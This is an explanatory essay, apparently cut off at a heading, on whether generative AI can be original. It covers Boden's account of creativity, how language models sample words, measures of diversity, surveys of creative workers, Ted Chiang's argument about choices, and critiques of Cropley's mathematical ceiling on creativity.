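# Can generative AI be original? What users report and what research shows about creativity, prompting and sameness

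## What counts as creative or original?

Generative AI systems learn from existing text, pictures, music or code and produce new material of the same kind. Writers, illustrators, students and mathematicians who use these systems disagree about whether the results can be original, given that the systems learn from other people's work. A separate dispute is whether people's work grows more alike when many of them use the same few systems, even if each person gets something useful.

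In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything". She meant that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 1950 Alan Turing named this Lovelace's objection and restated it as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) starts its history of the question with Lovelace's remark and Turing's response. Nobody spells out orders for each sentence that a present-day system writes, so the objection is now about the material the system learned from.

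### How a language model writes

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take a stretch of text and give a probability to each word that could come next. In a simplified example from the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a word at random, weighted by those probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text, and the model works out new probabilities for the next word ("the" is now 0.77). This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the response. Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each prediction depends on the whole text so far, including the user's prompt and the model's own earlier words.

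The program could simply take the most probable word every time. The same prompt would then always lead to the same text, and the text would tend to be generic and repetitive. Drawing words strictly by their probabilities has a different fault. Each odd word is very unlikely, but a large vocabulary holds so many odd words that some get in and the sentences turn strange. Developers steer between the two with a setting called temperature. A January 2026 draft of the same book's chapter *Large Language Models* works through the arithmetic. The model first gives each word a raw score *u*: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The program divides each score by the temperature *T* and then turns the results into probabilities:

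p(word) = exp(u / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(u / T) over all the words)

At a temperature of 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44. This rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is nearly the same as always choosing the top word. At 10, the four words have almost equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. A high temperature makes unusual words more frequent, but that alone does not make the ideas more original.

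The scores come from training. Developers first run the model over billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which a user asked for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old, and the model replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

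Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or another model pick the better one, and train the model to make answers like it more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable. A further stage rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics. Each stage changes the probabilities of the assistant's words, so its writing partly reflects the taste of the people who picked the answers, as well as text from the web. Developers also place a fixed text, the system prompt, before whatever the user types. Claude's is thousands of tokens long, and everyone who uses the ordinary chat product starts from it.

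Developers train many image models on pictures with added random noise, and the models learn to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, such a model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step, until a picture is left.

### Novelty and value

Psychologists mostly use Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's "standard definition" of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness. Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the definition is widely accepted but has proved hard to turn into a score. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden requires ideas or artefacts to be "new, surprising, and valuable". Most writers on machine creativity still start from her account.

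The definition requires both novelty and usefulness. A random string of letters is almost certainly new but has no use, while a correct copy of a good recipe is useful but not new. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) makes the same point about research ideas, where novelty alone gives incoherent proposals and value alone gives redundant ones. Novelty is the easier requirement for a machine to meet. Boden remarked that a computer could pair up ideas forever, and that the difficulty was finding pairs with some intelligible link that people would value.

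These tests assess only the product. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) notes that a judge can rate novelty, surprise and value from the output alone. Some philosophers also consider the maker. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite Berys Gaut, who holds that a creative maker must show "flair", meaning purpose, understanding and judgement. By that standard, a fine new poem would not be enough to show that its maker had been creative. Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) treats whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. It separates this from the factual question of what computers can produce, which is the only one of the two that experiments can address.

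Boden also sorted creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity means finding something nobody had noticed within an accepted style or set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was legal, but commentators at first took it for a mistake. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms when he proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

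Boden admitted that the border between exploring and transforming is vague. She counted small tweaks to the rules as exploration, but any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether a change is more than a tweak. The claim that no model has shown transformational creativity therefore depends partly on who is judging. Transformation is also a demanding standard, since on Boden's account even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rarer transformations had opened.

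### New compared with what?

Boden asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but it would be odd to say the girl showed no imagination. Boden therefore distinguished psychological creativity, where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before.

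"New to the person who has it" is ambiguous when applied to a machine. Franceschelli and Musolesi count a text as psychologically novel for a model if it is not in the training data. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) instead compares an output with everything the system has produced before. The same tune could pass one test and fail the other.

When a person uses generative AI, judging originality involves four separate comparisons. For example, a student might ask an assistant for a fresh way to describe sleep.

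The answer may be new to the student, as the knitting image would be if the student did not know the play. Franceschelli and Musolesi call this novelty in the eye of the beholder, and they think it explains why people so often find a model's output creative when it is new neither to the model nor to history.

An output may be original in the sense that it is absent from the training data. The knitting image fails this test, because *Macbeth* is all over the web. Outsiders cannot easily run the test on most commercial models, because the developers do not publish their training data. The test also needs a rule for near copies, since a sentence with one word changed is strictly absent from the data. Franceschelli and Musolesi therefore also describe novelty as the degree to which a work differs from others of its class.

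An output may count as original if it is unlike what other people get. An image that appears nowhere in the training data could still be the one that the assistant gives to half of the students who ask. Checking for this requires only a large sample of answers to the same prompt. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to pull models away from obvious ideas, measured novelty against one reference set, then against the ideas that all the tested models gave to the same prompt. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel on the first measure, but the models' ideas still looked much alike on the second.

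An idea may also be new to everyone, which is Boden's historical sense. No one can prove this, even in principle, because the same idea may sit in an unread notebook. The most anyone can say is that it is new as far as anyone knows. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that models commonly learn from nearly all available text, so a work outside the training data has some chance of being new to the world as well. This isn't certain, because the data stop at some date and leave out whatever never reached the web.

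Much of the disagreement about originality comes from people answering different questions in this list. A novelist delighted by a plot twist is answering the first, while a critic who calls the same twist stale may be answering the third or fourth, so they could both be right.

### One good work and a varied group

All four comparisons judge a single work, but diversity is a property of a group of works, and a group can become less diverse even as every work in it improves. Suppose ten people working alone write children's stories with ten different plots. Now suppose eight of them instead use the same plot, suggested by the same assistant. If that plot is good, a judge who reads the stories one at a time may score the second set higher, though a publisher who wanted a varied list would still prefer the first.

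How varied is the second group? It has three distinct plots, but one of them accounts for nearly everything. Ecologists have the same difficulty with a wood that holds a thousand oaks, one birch and one ash. Their answer is the effective number of species, or for stories the effective number of ideas: how many equally common ideas would give the same spread as the uneven mix. If *pᵢ* is the share of the group that has idea *i*, then

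D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The part inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain we would be about which idea a randomly chosen person had. With ten different plots, each share is 0.1, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, and D is 10. In the second group, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The common plot adds 0.179 to the entropy and the other two add 0.230 each, for a total of 0.639, so D is about 1.9. These ten writers are about as varied as a group split evenly between two plots.

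Taking the exponential of entropy matters because a community of N equally common species should have a diversity of N, while its entropy is only log N. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies these ecological measures to AI-made pictures of places, repeats this point from the ecologist Lou Jost. The first group of writers looks 3.6 times as varied as the second by entropy, but is 5.3 times as varied by effective number.

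The formula belongs to a family called the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give rare items. One version ignores shares and would count three plots in the second group. Another gives more weight to common items and would score the group at about 1.5. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses the exponential of the entropy to measure the variety of factual claims that language models make, because it balances frequent and rare claims. Scores also depend on sample size. Ten writers can never score above ten, and a small sample captures most of the variety in a repetitive source but misses much of it in a varied one, so a fair comparison has to allow for what the sample missed.

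Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that diversity is not good in itself and that its value depends on the task. A model should give the same answer each time it is asked for the capital of France, but not each time it is asked for story ideas. Some questions call for both consistency and variety. When asked how to manage severe chronic pain, a model should vary the treatments it lists but never the safe dose.

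### Measuring how alike two texts are

The story example assumes that someone can tell when two plots are the same. Ten thousand stories make about fifty million pairs, too many for anyone to read. Most studies therefore compare texts by computer, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a word or a whole text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Each list marks a point in space. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "sweet" lies close to "honey" and "candy" and farther from "soup".

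The usual score for closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The top part is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Each list can be drawn as an arrow in space, and the bottom part is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

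Suppose we count how often three words appear near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets the list (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. "Information" is more common than "digital", so the arrow for its list is about twice as long, but the cosine divides by the lengths, which removes this difference. Embeddings in current systems have hundreds of entries or more, and unlike in this example, a person cannot tell what any single entry means.

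To score the novelty of one idea, researchers measure how far its embedding lies from those in the chosen reference set. To score the diversity of a group, they commonly define the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, then average it over all pairs. Ten stories make 45 pairs. If eight of the stories are identical, 28 pairs have a distance of zero, and if the remaining pairs stay as far apart as before, the average falls by 62 per cent. The effective number for the same ten stories fell by 81 per cent. Percentages from studies that use different measures are therefore hard to compare.

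Another method groups the ideas first. In one analysis, *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) embedded 990 ideas from each source, linked any two whose cosine similarity passed a threshold, and counted each connected cluster as one concept. Each cluster's share of the ideas could then go into the formula for the effective number. However, the threshold is a choice, and links form chains. If A is close to B and B to C, all three count as one concept even when A and C have little in common.

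Both wording and meaning affect these scores. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) lists embeddings as one of several ways to measure the variety of a model's output, alongside counts of repeated word sequences and tests of whether the propositions in two texts differ. It notes that literal repetition also makes embeddings more similar. Two stories with the same plot but different prose can therefore score as less similar than a reader would judge them, and two stories with different plots but the same style can score as more similar.

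## What do people who use these tools for creative work report?

People who use generative AI for creative work know whether an answer was new to them and whether it helped, but it's harder for them to tell whether other users got the same answer or whether the idea was new to everyone. Their overall opinions of AI also differ greatly between surveys, and much of the difference probably comes from where researchers recruited participants.

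### Who answered the surveys

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of these, 99 per cent disliked generative AI and 85 per cent never used it in their work. Jiang, who is an illustrator, found 35 of them at a professional convention and through trusted artists. The other 343 answered a form that artists in Jiang's network shared on social media, and had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. The researchers warn that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong, negative views.

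Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, got much more positive reports from 125 creative professionals. Nearly half were writers and about a fifth were visual artists, with smaller groups of filmmakers, designers, musicians and craft workers. Anthropic found them on crowdworker platforms, which pay people for short online tasks, and a program built on Claude interviewed each of them for 10 to 15 minutes. About 97 per cent said AI saved them time, and 68 per cent said it improved the quality of their work. Anthropic acknowledges that people from such platforms may be unusually positive about AI or experienced with it, and that talking to an AI about AI may have changed their answers.

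Both sets of figures may be accurate for the people who answered, but neither shows what share of all artists like AI or find its output original.

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025) reports Clementine Collett's survey of 258 published novelists and 74 literary agents and publishing professionals. The university's account does not explain how Collett chose them. A third of the novelists used AI in their writing process, mainly for tasks such as looking up information. About 8 per cent used it to edit text they had written without it, and 97 per cent were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

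*2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), the Game Developers Conference's yearly survey, covers more than 2,300 people who work in games. About 36 per cent used generative AI at work, and 52 per cent thought it was bad for the industry. The share who thought so was 30 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in 2024, but the organisers advise against most comparisons between years because they changed the questionnaire and tried to reach a wider group in 2026.

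These totals are weak evidence about originality. When GDC asked what guided people's decisions about using AI, the most common objections concerned the sources of the training data, energy use and lost jobs. A concept artist could find a model's pictures highly original and still oppose it on all three grounds. People may also approve of AI for other reasons, such as higher earnings. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), which surveyed creative professionals as part of an evaluation of AI models, 80 per cent expected AI to enhance creativity, 70 per cent expected it to create new forms of creativity, and 66 per cent said they had earned more since they began using it. People's comments on particular outputs are more useful for judging originality than their general opinions of the technology.

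### Stock plots and a house look

Writers' complaints are fairly consistent. Writers who worked with language models in a 2024 study objected to repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings that preached a moral, according to the summary in *Fabula* (2026), a paper about building a storytelling tool with writers. The novelist Vauhini Vara, quoted in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

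AI-written plots attract similar criticism outside English. For *Creative Convergence or Imitation* (2026), researchers working with a team of experts, including an online novelist, had popular Chinese language models continue the same novel openings five times. They describe a standard story in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. Many respondents to the Cambridge survey expected AI to make fiction blander and more formulaic. They were predicting its effect on the book trade, and few of the novelists surveyed wrote with AI, so their view is weaker evidence about the tools than a regular user's complaint would be.

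The caution that produces inoffensive endings can also exclude a subject altogether. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) cites work by Taylor and colleagues in which queer artists struggled with image models that were relentlessly positive and avoided sexuality. These artists couldn't easily get pictures of what they wanted to depict.

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the longest record of how such opinions change. It surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 of them professionals, every year from 2021 to 2025. All were recruited through social media, and 13 were still taking part at the end. One question asked, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether using AI might make artworks more alike and reduce individual style. The average answer fell from 7.40 in 2022 to 2.57 in 2024. In 2022,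 one painter said of the AI art that people were posting everywhere, "to me they all look the same". People leaving the study cannot explain the drop. Fifteen painters answered in 2022, and even if the two who had left by 2024 had both answered 10, the other 13 would have averaged 7.0.

The painters' worry remained fairly low in 2025, but in that year's interviews six of them complained that AI pictures had become monotonous. One called them "too perfect in a way that feels unsettling", and another said that after a while the works flooding every platform "all start to look the same". A painter who has learned to control the tool may feel that her own style is safe and still be tired of everyone else's pictures. According to the interviews, the complaint came back because AI images, which many of the painters had dismissed as ugly in 2022, were all polished in the same way by 2025.

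Other artists have judged AI versions of their own work. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), researchers showed contemporary artists ChatGPT's imitations of three of their pieces. The artists gave the imitations low marks, especially for how well they could recognise their own style in them. One wondered who had taught AI to paint, because the results looked like "the Munich Academy of Art from 1900". In a follow-up, *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), the artists thought imitations by Google's Gemini were closer to their work. Most still regarded them as "artistic comments" on the originals with little originality of their own, and the artist Oana Năstăsache complained of surfaces placed "without any sense of composition". Artists are well placed to judge imitations of their own style, but these artists knew that a machine had made the pictures and had obvious reasons to dislike being copied.

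Some people object to AI output in general. A visual artist who answered the GDC survey asked why anyone would replace human creativity with "a regurgitated amalgamation of everything that's come before". One of the Chinese painters asked in 2022, "Can patching things together really count as creativity?" Both objections rest on claims about how the systems work, and even years of using them does not show whether those claims are true.

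### More places to start

The most common creative use is finding ideas. Among the game workers who used generative AI, 81 per cent used it for research or brainstorming, 19 per cent to make assets such as artwork, and 5 per cent for features that players would see. One audio director told GDC that none of the AI material at their studio "survives to a stage where players experience it".

A music producer told Anthropic that when a track needs lyrics, they ask ChatGPT or Claude for a long list of "interesting word pairings" and try them over the instrumental. This often leads to a hook, or at least the seed of a song. The case fits Boden's remark that a computer could pair up ideas forever. The model supplies the pairs easily, and the producer does the harder part of hearing which one works. It hardly matters if most of the list is stale, as long as one pairing is unexpected.

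Several of the Chinese painters used AI in a similar way. One saved AI-made comic characters on a phone for their colour schemes. Another had a model make a rough sketch from the general idea of a commission, then showed it to the client to settle the direction before drawing anything. A painter who had been hostile to AI in 2022 was surprised by its progress a year later and said the images sometimes "gave me new ideas". Meng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which artists treated a model's mistakes as unplanned opportunities.

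Much of the praise in Anthropic's interviews is for speed rather than originality. A web writer went from 2,000 words of polished copy a day to more than 5,000. A photographer cut the delivery time for edited pictures from 12 weeks to about three, and used some of the time saved to make adjustments they would once have missed. Saving time on routine work could leave more time for invention, but the interviews don't show how often it does.

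Some users lose track of whose ideas they are using. All 125 participants said they wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist described the concepts as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician said that a software plugin "has most of the control". But a gamebook writer said that the AI had rarely driven the decisions and that there was "only the illusion of collaboration".

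Some painters have set rules to prevent this. One sketches by hand, lets AI add the colour, then corrects and refines the picture. Another always keeps some part for herself, such as the character's face, because "that's where I feel my identity still lives".

### Ted Chiang and the argument from choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) makes a well-known case against AI art. He proposes that art "results from making a lot of choices". Nearly every word in a story is a decision, so someone who writes a ten-thousand-word story makes roughly ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to supply the rest, and Chiang sees two ways for it to do so. It can average what other writers have done, which gives bland prose, or mimic one writer, which gives a derivative story.

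If this is right, it also explains why users complain of sameness. Two people who write similar prompts would each make one in a hundred of the choices, and the same program would make the rest for both.

Chiang expects the reply that people once doubted photography too. He answers that a camera turned out to offer a vast number of choices, which is why professionals' photographs look different from amateurs', and that a text box offers far fewer. He also rejects the idea that the large choices matter most. In his view, someone who has a great idea for a novel but considers the sentences a nuisance has misunderstood what a novel is.

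Chiang discusses one exception, the film director Bennett Miller, who used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to make pictures for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. Miller wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise the results repeatedly, and generated more than a hundred thousand images to arrive at twenty. Chiang accepts that a person with very fine control over an image generator could deserve to be called an artist. But he thinks companies have little reason to build tools for people like Miller, because the selling point is a large result for little effort. Miller has said that later versions of DALL-E did not give comparable results. Chiang's argument is therefore narrower than his title suggests, and is strongest against short prompts and products designed for people who write them.

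Several critics replied to Ted Chiang. Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objects that Chiang leaves no room for the many ways someone might use the technology. Tim Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, finds Chiang's definition of art "pretty darn vague". Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI has written poor poetry so far, but sees this as an unsolved puzzle and doubts that the nature of the technology rules out good work.

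Boucher's complaint about vagueness matters because the argument depends on what counts as a choice. Miller rejected about five thousand images for each one he kept. If rejecting an image is a choice, he made a great many, and so does a painter who reworks an AI colouring by hand. Chiang's best answer is that art requires choices "at every scale". Someone who generates ten stories and keeps the best has made a real choice, but has not chosen its individual sentences. The disagreement is therefore about whether picking and revising finished material can replace making the small parts oneself. I expect the answer to differ between a list of word pairings and a novel.

 

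Novelty is not central to Chiang's own view. He points out that a sincere "I'm sorry" means something even though millions of people have said it before, and that a work is new because it comes from its maker's particular life. In remarks published by the German university TU Dresden the following year, he called art "a concentrated form of intention" and generative AI "a dilution of intention". Like Gaut's demand for flair, this is a condition on the maker, so measuring a text's novelty could not prove him wrong. His claim that the output is bland can be tested, and it may become outdated sooner. He called AI fiction "terrible" in August 2024, and *Fabula* notes that newer models seem to write better. Another reply, *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, points out that people can accept that algorithms produce art and still fear the effects of their widespread commercial use.

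### How makers rate their own AI-assisted work

Chiang's point about intention has a counterpart in how people feel about what they have made. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator*, ran three studies at the University of Essex with 651 adults from the United States and Britain. They found them on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only people who used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled one creative work that they had made alone and one that they had made with AI, then rated both on seven-point scales. The second study, with 250 people in Britain, had the fullest set of ratings:

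| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Contains the maker's love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Took effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Is unique | 5.42 | 4.21 |
| Is creative | 5.36 | 4.48 |
| Is of good quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |

The gap was largest for love and among the smallest for quality, so people thought the AI-assisted work was nearly as good but much less their own. They also reported more guilt, shame and disgust about it, though each averaged below 2 out of 7.

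The researchers then examined which of the other gaps went along with the gap in authenticity. People who saw much less love in their AI-assisted work also tended to have felt much less authentic, and love statistically accounted for about 55 per cent of the difference. Uniqueness explained almost nothing more once love, effort, quality and expensiveness were taken into account. The makers rated their AI-assisted work as less unique, but that does not seem to be why it felt less like theirs.

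None of this shows that AI caused the feelings. Carson and colleagues did not assign anyone to work with or without AI, because they doubted that a set task would matter enough to people. Someone may knit a blanket for a friend by hand and use AI for a flyer, but they would have loved the blanket more even if they had made both without AI. In the British study, 59 people recalled a craft, hobby or DIY project they had made alone, and only 25 recalled one made with AI. In the third study, the researchers tried to change how much love people saw in their unassisted work by having them read about either the passion or the routine of creating. The ratings barely changed, so that study could not test whether love produces the sense of authenticity.

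In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), some people wrote essays without a language model and others had access to one. Those who relied on the model heavily rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without it did, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else. Those who used it only for information or advice rated their essays' creativity and voice much as the control group did.

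### What users cannot see

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a person's work resembles other people's. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which people often did not realise that their essays were becoming alike, and another by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which users were pleased with ideas that clustered together. According to the paper, writers can easily see whether a text is fluent and coherent, but they need to see other people's results to find out whether someone else would get much the same one. Chat assistants don't show them those results. The painters who complained of sameness had seen it on forums and in galleries, where many people's pictures appear together.

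People may also misjudge how much of the work they hand over. In Anthropic's larger sample of 1,000 workers from all kinds of jobs, 65 per cent said that AI mainly assisted them and 35 per cent that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, the figures were 47 and 49 per cent. The two groups were different people, and some users may rework the output after the chat ends, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was mistaken.

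The surveys also miss many people. Apart from the Chinese painters, nearly all participants live in North America, Europe or another rich English-speaking country. Musicians are scarce, with only a few among Anthropic's 125, and audio workers made up about 2 per cent of GDC's respondents. Most of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed do not use AI, so they know its output mainly from clients and social media. Carson and colleagues excluded anyone who rarely uses it. People who work with models as intensively as Miller did are so rare that a general survey would reach only a handful.

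## Does training on existing data rule out original work?

The game artist who called AI output a "regurgitated amalgamation" and the painter who doubted that patching things together was creative both objected to how the systems work, and some researchers make the same objection. Shackell, of Queensland University of Technology, proposes calling what AI does "generic" creativity, arguing that a model can provoke new thoughts in people but cannot escape the limits of its training data. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) reports that critics think reliance on existing data confines models to "incremental creativity".

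The argument that training on existing data rules out original work depends on each of these steps. A model has nothing to draw on except its training data. It writes by picking words that are likely given those data, so its output is what the data would lead anyone to expect. At best it rearranges existing pieces, and a rearrangement of other people's work is not original.

### Cropley's ceiling

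David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, tried in 2025 to turn the step about likely words into a calculation. His employer, the University of South Australia (2025), announced that he had found "a built-in mathematical ceiling" on what language models can create. Dolan (2025) explains the calculation in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*.

Cropley takes the two requirements of the standard definition, originality and effectiveness, and multiplies them to get a score. He ties both to the probability of the next word. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it is probable, and for the same reason it surprises nobody. "Red wrench" or "growling cloud" would be a surprise but would make little sense. Cropley therefore treats novelty as the opposite of effectiveness, so that one falls by as much as the other rises. If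 effectiveness is *p*, novelty is 1 − *p*, and

creativity = p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

A square is never negative, so the score cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches at a probability of 0.5. A word with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 scores only 0.09.

Cropley then compares 0.25 with the "Four C" model, which psychologists use to describe levels of human creativity, and places the figure on the border between everyday amateur work and professional work. He also cites tests in which AI stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentile of human ones. He told the university that an LLM "never will" make something truly original and effective, as a skilled writer occasionally can.

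The 0.25 ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that novelty and effectiveness add up to 1, because any two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25. A human author's next word also has a probability, which a language model can estimate, so the formula would cap Shakespeare at 0.25 too. Dolan reports Cropley's view that people can exceed this limit because they can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness. But they can do so only if an improbable word can be a very good one, and that word would be just as good if a program wrote it. Cropley says he is judging the product and not the process, so two identical sentences ought to get the same score.

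Suppose a detective story has the line "The cat sat on the evidence." Given only the words "The cat sat on the", both "evidence" and "growling cloud" are improbable endings, but only "evidence" makes a joke. After three pages about a careless detective, a model might give "evidence" a fairly high probability, and the line could still make a reader laugh.

The figure of 0.25 depends on how one measures surprise. Information theory uses −ln *p* instead of 1 − *p*, which makes the score peak at about 0.37, when the probability is also about 0.37. Surprise has no upper limit on this scale, so we can't use either peak to judge how far a model is from genius. Dolan lists the straight-line relation between novelty and effectiveness as a simplification, and notes that the calculation leaves out elaborate prompting and human editing. The percentile rankings are better evidence, but they describe particular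 models on particular tests and can't establish limits on later models.

### From one word to a whole work

Readers judge a story as a whole. Suppose a model writes twenty words, each with a probability of 0.5, the level at which Cropley's score is highest. Multiplying those probabilities shows that the model would write that exact sequence only about once in a million attempts. With a hundred such words, the odds are about one in 10³⁰. Even a hundred words with a probability of 0.9 each make a passage that would come up only about once in 38,000 attempts.

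Cropley's formula gives absurd results for whole passages, because the probability of a text doesn't measure how well it does its job. The twenty-word sentence has a probability of about 0.000001, so its novelty is almost perfect, its effectiveness is almost nil, and its score is about one in a million. *Hamlet* and any long email would score far lower.

This reply to Cropley proves less than it may seem to, because a rare string of words need not be good or contain a new idea. Many different sentences can express the same idea, and the probability that a model expresses the idea is the sum of the probabilities of those sentences. If a model can produce one plot in a million wordings, each with a probability of one in two million, two users will almost never see the same text, but about half of all users will get that plot.

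*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested whether unusual sequences of words are a good sign of creativity. Readers were more likely to call an expression creative if it contained them, but they were an unreliable sign. The open model OLMo-2 wrote "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", which scored high for novelty, but a reader complained that it mixed its metaphors. Readers also found some expressions creative even though their wording was common.

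### Is a recombination unoriginal?

People learn from existing work too. Iliya Rybchin, who runs an AI consulting firm, says in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* that human and machine creators are both "recombining stored patterns under constraints". A chef who invents a dish has tasted thousands of others, and a novelist has read other novels. If a rearrangement can never be original, most human art isn't original either. Boden counted combination as one kind of creativity.

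Rybchin goes further, arguing that if creativity means connecting unconnected dots, "the entity with the most dots wins." That overlooks Boden's point that the hard part is finding the good pairs. A thousand ideas make about half a million pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. James Lei, who runs a class-action claims company, gave Live Science a better formula, "generation plus selection against a purpose".

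Sometimes the user supplies the interesting combination of ideas. In 2023 Franceschelli and Musolesi discussed language models' ability to write poems about mathematical theories. They suspected that readers are surprised by the choice to put a theory into verse, an idea that came from the user.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because people get information that nobody has written down, for example by tasting a dish or running an experiment. Shackell considers this the key difference, and says human creativity comes from a "clash of mind and world" that models lack. In a Live Science interview, the publisher Alesha Brown points to childhood trauma, moral conflict and the willingness to lose relationships over a book. She adds that this is an argument about agency and depth, not proof that AI can never match people.

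Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out how far recombination can go in small image generators. Such a generator makes a picture by removing noise, and one that did this perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At every step it would estimate which training picture lay under the noise and move the image towards it. Each move would strengthen the estimate and make the next move bigger, until the image had turned into one of the training pictures.

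Real models fall short of this ideal, and Kamb and Ganguli traced this to two features of the networks they studied. Such a network processes each pixel using only a small neighbourhood around it, and it processes a pattern the same way wherever it occurs in the picture. Without the first feature, it could produce only shifted copies of the training pictures. With both, different parts of the image move towards patches from different training pictures, forming a mosaic in which each patch fits its neighbours. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches.

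Kamb and Ganguli's theory uses formulas with one adjustable value to predict the individual images that trained networks make from given noise. On four collections of small pictures, the typical match between predicted and actual images was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best type of network, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to about 0.77 on one collection for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of the picture influence one another. The theory also explains why image models sometimes draw people with too many limbs. They make each patch agree with the patches beside it, without checking the total number of limbs.

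These pictures are literally remixes, but many look nothing like any single training picture, so calling something a remix doesn't tell us how much it differs from its sources. Large commercial image models are harder to analyse. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) concludes that their apparent creativity is, by default, mostly a recombination of concepts and styles from the training data, and that moving further from that data usually takes careful prompting.

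### Can examples alone teach a system to make something new?

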